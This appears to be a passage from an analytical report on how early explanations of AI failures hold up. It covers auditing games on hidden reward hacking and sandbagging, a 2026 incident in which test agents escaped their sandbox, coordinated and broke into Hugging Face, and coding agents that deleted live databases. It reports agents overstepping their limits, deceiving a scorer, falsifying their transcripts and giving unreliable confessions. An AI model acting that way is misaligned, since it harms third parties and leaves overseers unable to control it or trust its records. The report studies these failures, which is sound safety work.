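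*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the strongest published system solved 34% to 47% of cases, depending on which company's data it was working on. Without its store of troubleshooting knowledge, the same system solved only 10% to 16%. In their own experiments, Gopal and Krishnan extracted rules about which signals point to which fault from failures in one installation of a system. Giving these rules to a model diagnosing a second installation raised its share of solved cases from 14.1% to 35.9%. Rules written from only the list of faults and measurements, without past failures, raised it to just 19.2%. Experience with the system being diagnosed seems to matter a great deal.

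Models also tend to stop too soon. Gopal and Krishnan observed that OpenRCA's own agent often left files unopened and settled on the first anomaly it detected. They also gave a second agent the correct answer and had it work backwards to check whether the evidence had been available. In some cases it had, and the first agent had misread or ignored it. But they warn that anyone who knows the answer can build a chain of evidence that would not have identified it beforehand. Later accounts of real incidents can likewise make an early mistake look more avoidable than it was. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 16 common reasoning failures in models that diagnose cloud software and finds that some of them predict whether the final answer will be wrong.

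Models sometimes reach the correct diagnosis without a sound investigation. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), GPT-5 reached the right diagnosis on incomplete evidence in 33.1% of cases on one test application and 29.4% on another. Typically, a model saw a symptom in a log that often goes with a certain fault, named that fault and never checked the faulty part. *Cloud-OpsBench* calls this "premature diagnostic termination", which is much the same as premature closure. *DataTrace* (2026) describes the same problem in OpenRCA's successor, OpenRCA 2.0, whose developers found that a large share of correct identifications were not properly grounded in the evidence. A correct first diagnosis may therefore be partly luck, and the same habits may produce a wrong one next time.

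How hard a planted software fault is to diagnose depends on how the testers choose it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) describes a test designed to be hard, with faults that spread from one service to others. Its developers injected 9,152 faults and kept 1,430 that had a noticeable effect on users. Eleven leading methods ranked the true cause first in 21% of cases on average, and the best method did so in 37%.

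### Auditing games

A fault in a model's training is harder to find than a bad step, because no transcript records it. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team trains a hidden flaw into a model and another team tries to find it. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, the model pursued reward hacking and had been trained to conceal it. Three of four teams uncovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

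Auditors did much worse in a later game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. The auditors could question the models and examine their internal activity, and had a combined 160 hours to work. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two that underperformed and flagging all three of the others. The opposing team had given those three odd habits, such as using double negatives, as decoys.

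The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, which requires access to the weights. Training on a single correct answer restored the models with the fault to full performance, which exposed the one the auditors had missed. But it sometimes improved models without the fault too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Five models are far too few to estimate an error rate, and an opponent who plants decoys makes the task harder than diagnosing an accident. Still, the game shows how easily investigators looking for a particular fault can wrongly conclude that a system has it.

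Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They trained 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias against AI regulation, into 56 models. The agent had ten guesses per model and succeeded if any of them was right. When it could only hold ordinary conversations with the model, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts.

Access to the weights helped less than one might expect. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about 4 points on those with the strongest training against confessing. The agent succeeded 58.0% of the time overall with the best tool, which had models continue many pieces of raw text outside any conversation. This tool worked especially well on models that had learned the behaviour from documents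 describing it, probably because they reproduced similar text. In another case, the agent had a model write the user's side of a conversation. The model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to discover that the model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

The auditors in these two later studies never saw the training data, but some of the biggest successes came from recovering traces of it. How the developers had trained a model also affected the success rate more than most of the tools did. Average success across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Outsiders who blame a chatbot's training usually can't tell whether the model is an easy or a hard one to diagnose.

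Some of the wrong guesses resemble mistakes people make about real incidents. One model grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and although the agent had summaries that described this directly, it misread the behaviour as sycophancy, a more familiar problem. A tool meant to make models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because it often led models to report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

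### From test scores to a first public explanation

None of these scores estimates how often first accounts fail. The tests are easier than real incidents in one important way, because the diagnosing model knows that the cause is somewhere in the material it has received. Researchers often ensure this by discarding cases that don't fit. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 natural failures and removed 12 before scoring because the agent's behaviour had not caused them. An investigator who blamed the agent for all 100 would have been wrong about those 12, whichever step they chose. The tests are harder in other ways, because most of the models had a single attempt, while a company's engineers know their own system, can question colleagues and can run experiments for weeks.

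The scores are more useful as a guide to which parts of an explanation to trust. On the same failures, diagnoses identified the right component more often than the exact error, and in Who&When Pro they identified the type of error least often. A first diagnosis that names only the coding agent is therefore fairly likely to be right, but it is little help to whoever has to repair the agent. A diagnosis that names the precise mistake and its cause is more useful, but it deserves more doubt until someone has changed the suspected cause and rerun the system.

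## Incomplete records: the 2026 Hugging Face break-in

Investigators of a real incident usually get the evidence in pieces and may not know how much is missing, whereas most diagnosis tests give the model all of it at the start. In one well-documented case from July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The explanation changed several times over the next six weeks as investigators obtained more records.

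The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, the agent has to use a specified flaw in a given piece of software to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents installed software through Artifactory, a shared package store. They found ways to use it to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another.

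### An outage treated as a security fault

The first diagnosis was internal and came before the break-in. On July 4, heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, responders opened a security incident on July 5 and found that someone had gained administrator access to Artifactory. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route to administrator access and brought a rebuilt copy online on July 6. Hacking tests resumed on July 7. By July 8, agents had reached the internet again through a different weakness and started a new message board in the rebuilt copy.

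The responders were right to repair the security fault. But since May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, sharing ways around its restrictions. In late May an internal OpenAI team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using this message board. On June 27 responders to a separate alert traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and identified the improvised board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

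OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. The evidence they needed was therefore elsewhere in the company. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical review, objects that the technical report omits the employees' reasoning, so readers cannot tell why the staff on call thought the run could continue. In August OpenAI was still reviewing how it had handled the early signs.

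This diagnosis was internal, so it is not a first account as defined here, but by the same standard it was displaced. The repair accidentally tested the diagnosis, as an ablation would. Responders removed the fault they had blamed, and the agents escaped again almost as soon as testing resumed. The agents' tendency to look for a way out and share what they found mattered more than any single vulnerability.

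### Two companies with different records

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system that carried out the whole attack. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It still could not tell whose agents they were. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company had not determined which model was behind the agents, or even whether it was a hosted model or one the attackers had downloaded and run without restrictions.

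Hugging Face also used AI to investigate. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety guardrails blocked requests to analyse the malicious software, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own machines instead.

OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but took four days to connect them with the news of the breach. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a security alert about Artifactory led OpenAI to begin shutting down its ExploitGym runs, but nothing yet linked the alert to Hugging Face.

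On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package store while investigating. The two companies identified the source by comparing their findings.

The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It wrote that they had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. OpenAI called its findings preliminary but also wrote that "all evidence" supported this reading. It had linked the two incidents only a day earlier, so it can hardly have examined more than a fraction of the transcripts. The post did not say how many agents took part or that they had worked together, and it sometimes referred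 only to "the model". It also did not mention the July outage.

OpenAI later added dated updates above the original text. One clarified that the more capable of the two models involved, which the post had called "pre-release", was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. Because the original text is still there, readers can judge how accurate the first account was.

### From "the model" to 700 agents

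According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the public learned of the agents' coordination when OpenAI described their message board at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. Three weeks later, OpenAI published its technical report and a summary. On the same day, METR published an independent investigation by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

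METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and July 13, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of these, about 95% ran on the research prototype and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

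The board began with a request for help from an agent whose task was impossible. A second agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget took over its notes and began assigning work to others. METR sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had received assignments that could be traced to this organiser. Some agents volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own task but might produce information for the rest. On July 11, after one agent showed that it could read files from a Hugging Face server, hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part.

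This coordination adds a cause that the July account left out. If a single model had become fixated on a goal, investigators would look mainly at how it pursues goals, but here the agents also influenced one another. One acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task, then continued because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists agents adopting goals from one another among four patterns that contributed to the incident. The company is now building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which the July account gave little reason to do.

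OpenAI's August reports also cover training and the organisation, the two levels for which the EchoLeak case had no public findings. The company reviewed the chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts) from past training runs. In one run that contributed to the prototype, agents increasingly probed the infrastructure around them, and serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. For example, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it got access to the original, copied it and earned a high reward.

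These findings are harder to check than the account of the attack. OpenAI published graphs of the trends but not the underlying transcripts, and METR did not investigate the training or OpenAI's claims about it. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But its investigators had used lessons from the incident to make their monitors better at spotting such behaviour, so the result may be weak evidence of how well a monitor would have worked in July.

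### The dispute over motive

Within hours of starting the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags, which were the answers to their tasks. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they did not simply submit them. An agent with an impossible task could not pass such a check honestly. The agents therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked.

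OpenAI's version of the test did not include this second check. An agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag it already had, so the break-in could not have improved its score.

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer, rather than to steal answers. Part of its evidence is an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. AI analysts read the transcripts and found that 97 of these agents were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or records of other agents' runs. At least 86 agents therefore had both motives, so the conclusion depends on how the analysts ranked them. They judged the scorer to be the primary motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR had little time to check this ranking, and it warns that the two motives were often hard to separate. For example, an agent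 might want to see another agent's run for its solution or for clues about how the scorer had treated that run.

OpenAI's August post still calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, and the technical report says that the models tried to find or steal solutions from Hugging Face. But the post also says that most agents already had the correct flag, and that in many cases their reasoning about the imagined scorer caused them to continue the attack. OpenAI therefore accepts much of METR's evidence but keeps its original explanation.

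Part of the disagreement may be over whether "solution" means the flag, which most agents had, or a working method that used the intended flaw, which they lacked. An agent searching for such a method was both looking for a solution and trying to satisfy the scorer. But METR reports that many agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, and if they were right, there was no such method to find.

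The motive may also have changed over time. OpenAI describes an agent searching for ExploitGym solutions on July 9, two days before the 100 agents in METR's analysis joined the attack.

The two explanations call for different fixes. If the agents were trying to get the answers, OpenAI should put the answers out of reach. If they were trying to deceive a scorer, removing impossible tasks or giving agents an acceptable way to report them would help more. There is good evidence that impossible tasks contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, which would make sense under either explanation.

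In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their search for answers to be cheating. METR's findings cast doubt on this. Agents often wrote that their actions were unintended or outside their task, and one noted that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did, though a few refused to take part.

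The table lists grades for the successive explanations. The July 21 account has two rows because its description of the attack held up better than its explanation of the motive.

| Explanation | Cause named | What later evidence added | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's responders, July 5 (internal) | A security fault in the package store | Agents escaped again after the repair and had been sharing methods | Displaced |
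| Hugging Face, July 16 | An autonomous AI agent system of unknown origin | The agents came from an OpenAI test | Deepened |
| OpenAI, July 21, on the attack | Models under test exploited a series of security flaws | About 700 agents cooperated, and OpenAI had missed earlier signs | Deepened |
| OpenAI, July 21, on the motive | The models wanted test solutions | Most agents already had the flag and wanted to deceive the scorer | Displaced according to METR, deepened according to OpenAI |

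Later evidence did not reverse any of these explanations. Hugging Face's explanation held up well partly because the company said it did not know the source, instead of naming one that could turn out to be wrong.

### How METR's understanding followed the data

METR's investigators visited OpenAI three times and spent about six days there in total. Each time they had more transcripts to work with.

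| Visit | Transcripts | Share of relevant activity covered | METR's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | Not yet known | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | Roughly 30% | Clearer on the agents' reasoning, but very unsure how sophisticated their coordination was |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% | Able to trace who assigned work to whom, and aware that agents had altered some records |

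The second set was limited by how it was selected as well as by its size. OpenAI had assembled it by searching for signs of the intrusion itself, so it over-represented agents that had carried out recognisable steps of the attack. Such a set can show how the break-in happened, but it is a poor guide to what the agents as a whole were doing. For the third visit, OpenAI instead searched for every ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the message board.

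OpenAI had given METR a copy of the message board as well as the transcripts. If the transcripts were complete, they should include the agent that wrote each message on the board. To measure what was missing, METR drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to an agent in the transcripts.

In the first attempt, during the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only 3 of those to their authors. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced 6 of the same 15, so a failed search can mean either that the transcript is missing or that the searcher overlooked it. OpenAI then tried to trace about 300 messages about the attack and succeeded with 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

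METR repeated the check on the third set, with another 100 messages. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them. For 6 others it identified the likely agent but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or had lost a section when the agent's virtual computer was reset. It could not trace the remaining message.

METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, the conventional margin of error gives a range of about 86% to 97% for the share recorded. A separate estimate, based on how much activity the resets had erased, was consistent with these results.

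The check covers only agents' posts on the main board. It would miss an agent that read the board and attacked Hugging Face without posting, as well as any messages sent elsewhere. METR found that some agents had also exchanged files through outside services, though its searches suggested that these carried only a small share of the communication.

The additional transcripts corrected some basic misunderstandings. During its first two visits, METR thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, it learned that PHASEONE was an agent's name, usually that of the organiser who had assigned much of the work. METR also learned only then that agents had altered parts of their transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

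METR could easily have stopped sooner. On August 3 it told OpenAI it was willing to go ahead with the existing data if its report described the gaps. A report based on that data could have disclosed the gaps and still missed the organiser and the altered records.

### Altered transcripts and unreliable analysts

Because the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, many of them looked for ways to falsify the evidence. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent had falsified parts of the record, for example by showing a command returning output that it had not returned. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Its searches had missed some alterations that it later found by other means.

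OpenAI's technical report says that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of false results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements could be true if the agents faked some results before the logging system recorded them, which would leave the logs intact but misleading. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it did not address the discrepancy.

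Investigators usually treat the transcript as the best evidence of what an agent did. After this incident, they have reason to compare it with records the agent could not easily change, such as the logs of the company it attacked.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so METR assigned most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR says it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without them, but that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of their errors.

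Some of these errors were plain mistakes. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Others were errors of judgement. In one case, an agent had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face with a description that made it look harmless, and the AI analyst reported this without making clear that it was deceptive. METR asked a second AI analyst to review the case. The second analyst suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

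METR saw this as part of its analysts' wider tendency to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so METR was using a model to investigate copies of itself. METR found no case of an analyst lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

These weaknesses make METR's 60% and 30% figures for motive less reliable than its count of the agents and its finding that they coordinated. When an AI analyst identifies the author of a message, a person can check the transcript. A judgement about an agent's primary motive is much harder to verify, and METR had barely checked the motive labels.

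Careful reports can differ even on simple facts. METR says the agent that found the first working Hugging Face credentials posted two of them to the board, while OpenAI says it posted 14.

OpenAI limited the independent investigation to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the first message boards in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the question of how training had produced the behaviour. Even within those dates, METR saw almost nothing from before July 7. It also could not establish why many agents, including all the main coordinators it had identified, stopped at about the same time early on July 12. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, and nobody knows how much further the agents would have gone.

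METR had no access to the research prototype, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, so it could not test its explanation of the motive by changing one condition and rerunning the agents. For example, a test could give one group of agents the original instructions and give another the same instructions plus the fact that the scorer checks only the flag. If the second group submitted its flags and left Hugging Face alone, that would strongly support METR's explanation.

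In a separate experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the lack of ordinary safeguards contributed to the break-in, but does not show what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face.

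## The AI system's own account of what went wrong

The quickest way to get an explanation of an AI agent's failure is to ask the agent. Within seconds it writes a fluent first-person answer, often with an apology, and people tend to read it as testimony. In two well-known cases, coding agents deleted a company's live data and then confessed. Both confessions described the agents' actions fairly well but were a poor guide to why the deletion had been possible, and one was wrong about whether the company could recover its data.

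### How a model produces an explanation

A language model writes an explanation the way it writes anything else, by producing a plausible continuation of the text so far. After a deletion, that text includes the agent's instructions, the commands it ran and the user's angry question. This is usually enough for a convincing story, whether or not the story matches what caused the action. Rereading the transcript also recreates some of the internal activity behind the model's earlier steps, so the model may have partial access to the real causes, but it can write a good answer without using that access.

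A model can even explain things that never happened. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes ChatGPT apologising, in a new conversation, for advice it had never given about hiring a giraffe.

People also invent reasons. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, in which participants confidently explained their choices with reasons that demonstrably weren't the causes. Investigators still interview human witnesses, who may remember things that no record contains. An agent's nearest equivalent to memory is the transcript, which investigators can often read for themselves.

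### The Replit deletion, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

The agent's account changed as Lemkin questioned it. At one point it wrote that the database "appears empty" and that "something happened" since his last login to clear the data, as Hackaday (2025) reports. Anyone could have inferred this from the empty database. The agent also admitted that it had broken an instruction to make no changes without permission. When Lemkin pressed it, it wrote that it had "panicked" and made "a catastrophic error in judgment", according to Tom's Hardware. Analytics India Magazine adds that the agent had assumed the command would be safe. Lemkin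 also asked it for a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support team. Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model* advises against this style of questioning.

Panicking and wrongly assuming that a command is safe are different explanations. Clearly labelled databases might help an agent that misjudged which data the command would affect, but it is hard to know what would fix "panic". The agent supposedly panicked because its queries returned no results. If this happened before the deletion, the missing results need explaining too.

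Lemkin's company, SaaStr, later gave a more useful explanation. It said the biggest problem was that the app's development and live versions shared a single database, which Lemkin's team had not realised. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted live data while working in development, and Replit began separating the two databases automatically. The reconstruction by Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. In it, an ordinary run of the software's tests was enough to cause the loss, without anything like panic.

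The agent was wrong about recovery. It told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin then found that the rollback worked, as his posts in LatestLY show. Replit had offered database rollback since May, when it launched a history feature whose checkpoints saved an app's data along with its code (Soto, 2025, *Replit App History*). The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide also described this feature. SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks, which could explain the false claim without any intent to deceive.

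Some of the press repeated the mistake. Hackaday stated as fact that Replit had no rollback features. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the AI's "own logs" confirmed the deletion was irreversible, which presented the agent's opinion as independent confirmation.

On the four-grade scale, the agent's account of its unauthorised command is graded "deepened", because the command was real and the shared database was an underlying cause. Its claim about recovery is graded "reversed". Its statement that it "panicked" has no grade because nobody has tested it.

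### The PocketOS confession, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found mismatched credentials while working in staging (a test copy of the system). It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that contained the live database at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

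The founder, Crane, asked the agent why it had done this and published its answer in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, presenting it as "the agent on the record, in writing". The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked this or read Railway's documentation. It quoted a rule against destructive commands and concluded that "I violated every principle I was given". The story drew 6.5 million views on X, according to Notebookcheck.

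Anyone could have written most of this account by comparing the transcript with the agent's rules. The guess about staging is the only part that would require inside knowledge, and Crane published no reasoning from before the deletion that would confirm it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* warned readers to be cautious because some of the details came from the chatbot itself.

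Crane's own analysis went well beyond the confession, blaming Cursor's safeguards and, above all, Railway's permissions, deletion process and backups. Railway responded within days in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which confirmed some of these criticisms and contradicted others.

| Claim | Who made it | Railway's later account |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the volume without being asked | The agent and Crane | Agrees |
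| The agent thought the deletion would affect only staging | The agent | Describes the deletion as a misguided attempt at a fix, without evidence about this belief |
| Every access token has full permissions | Crane | Narrower tokens existed, but the set-up process did not make the choice obvious |
| A request through the API (the interface for software) deletes a volume at once | Crane | True at the time, although the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion |
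| The backups disappeared with the data | Crane | The backups only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps copies elsewhere |

The confession, as Crane published it, doesn't mention the token's permissions or the lack of a deletion delay. Correcting either could have limited the damage, whatever the agent believed. Railway had notice of the deletion problem before the incident. A customer who lost a volume on April 13 asked for help in a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost*, and a Railway employee replied that deletions made through the API were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay to the API.

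This time the false alarm about backups came from Crane, not the agent. He relied on Railway's documentation, which stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Railway had restored the data by April 27, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), still lists the backups as deleted and reports "significant data loss".

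### Experiments with planted influences

Nobody can inspect the PocketOS agent to find its actual reason. But researchers can deliberately influence a model's answer and check whether the model mentions the influence. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues did this by showing models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always the first option. The models then tended to choose the first option, but their explanations generally justified the answer on its merits without mentioning the pattern, as *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts.

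In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering. Researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured one of the answers. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning acknowledged this in fewer than 2% of cases.

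Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained little of the difference.

These figures depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, nearly twice its earlier result, probably in part because his hints were more explicit and his judge's criteria for an acknowledgement were broader. When Young applied a second classification method to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. Investigators therefore cannot rely on any single disclosure rate to decide how much to trust an agent's account of an accident.

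Young found that models acknowledged a hint least often, in 35.5% of cases, when the hint was a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. A user who tells an agent what it did and then asks why gives it a similar cue. In Young's keyword counts, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A user who sees only the agent's reply may therefore miss influences that the reasoning mentions.

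Trying to improve a model's explanation of its own decision can make the explanation less reliable. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models were better at this. Guiding models with a rationale made their edits look more sensible to people, but the edits changed the models' decisions less reliably.

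### When a model's account deserves weight

The hint experiments measure omissions, so a chain of thought that leaves out a hint may still be right about everything it includes. Reasoning written before an act also has two advantages over a confession. It precedes any complaint, so it is not an attempt to satisfy one, and it is part of the input the model uses to produce its next step, so it can affect what happens.

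Young reports that Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted the written reasoning of Claude models and found that the effect on the answer differed substantially between tasks. Young also cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning can be very useful for monitoring even when it does not faithfully record the model's computation. In its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, METR relied on the agents' written reasoning to learn what they believed about their scorer, although some of the agents had falsified other parts of their transcripts.

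Reports after the event can be accurate too. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on insecure code without describing the code as insecure. The model could then state, "The code I write is insecure".

A more direct test of introspection is to alter a model's internal activity and ask the model whether it notices. When researchers added a pattern representing a concept, without changing the text the model read, Anthropic's Claude models could sometimes detect it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets demanding conditions for calling such a report introspective. For example, the report must be accurate, and it must not be something the model could have inferred from its own earlier output. The PocketOS confession was true, but most of it would fail the second condition.

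Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that detecting the added pattern shows self-monitoring. They included trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with no change to its internal activity. Four open-weight models often reported tampering anyway, so they seem to have detected something unusual without identifying it. The researchers had no access to the Claude model from the original experiment. In September 2026, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* reported a causal link between changes to a model's hidden states and its reports about them, with the visible text held fixed. There is now reasonable evidence that some self-reports draw on internal states, but noticing a change researchers have just made is much simpler than explaining a deletion many steps earlier.

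Results on models' explanations of their own behaviour conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared a model's explanation of its answer with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour in every family tested. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found almost no such advantage when models described how they would behave. Their descriptions scored 0.27 for fit with their own behaviour and 0.25 for fit with other models' behaviour.

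The two studies may conflict largely because they asked models for different things. A model might be able to explain something about why it gave a particular answer and still describe its general tendencies only in generic terms. A confession is closer to an explanation of a particular answer, so asking the agent for one is worthwhile, preferably before telling it what it did wrong.

### Checking an agent's explanation

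The easiest claims to check are those about events, which can be compared with records that the agent did not write. The Replit agent said a rollback would not recover the database, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement instead of relying on it.

A claim about what the agent believed takes more work to check. Investigators can look for that belief in the reasoning the agent wrote before it acted. If the PocketOS agent had written, before deleting the volume, that it belonged to staging, its later explanation would be much more credible. Investigators can also give the transcript to a different model and ask why the agent acted as it did. If that model gives the same reasons, the agent may still be right, but its confession adds little to what the transcript shows. Finally, they can ask fresh copies of the agent about a mistake that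 does not appear in the transcript. If the copies confess to that too, the original confession is very weak evidence.

Rerunning the agent with the supposed cause removed gives better evidence. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of experiment for ordinary model behaviour. In one case, the model Gemma misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for the code's output in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, which is strong evidence that the names had misled it.

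A similar test of the PocketOS confession would rebuild the task offline and warn the agent, in half of the runs, that the volume contained live data. If a mistaken belief about staging caused the deletion, the warning should nearly eliminate deletions. If the agent deleted the volume just as often with the warning, the confession would probably be wrong about the reason. A large drop would be harder to interpret, because the warning might also stop an agent that had never considered which environment it was in. If the agent hardly ever deleted the volume in either group, the test would not show whether the confession was right.

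Karvonen and colleagues caution that many of the explanations their method produces are probably incomplete or partly wrong, even though the measured effects of the edits are sound. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped an AI predictor judge which edits would change the model's behaviour. For now, then, these tools cannot replace rerunning the model.

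## Software faults mistaken for changes in the model

A fault in the harness, the system prompt or the serving software (which runs the model on the provider's machines) can make a chatbot or coding agent give worse answers even when the model hasn't changed. Users who notice worse answers tend to assume that the developer has changed the model, and the answers alone rarely show which part failed.

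In autumn 2025, OpenAI's coding agent Codex sometimes switched to another language in the middle of a sentence. This looked like an odd habit of the model. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), an account of the Codex team's investigation, traced it to a bug in the software that restricts which words the model can choose next.

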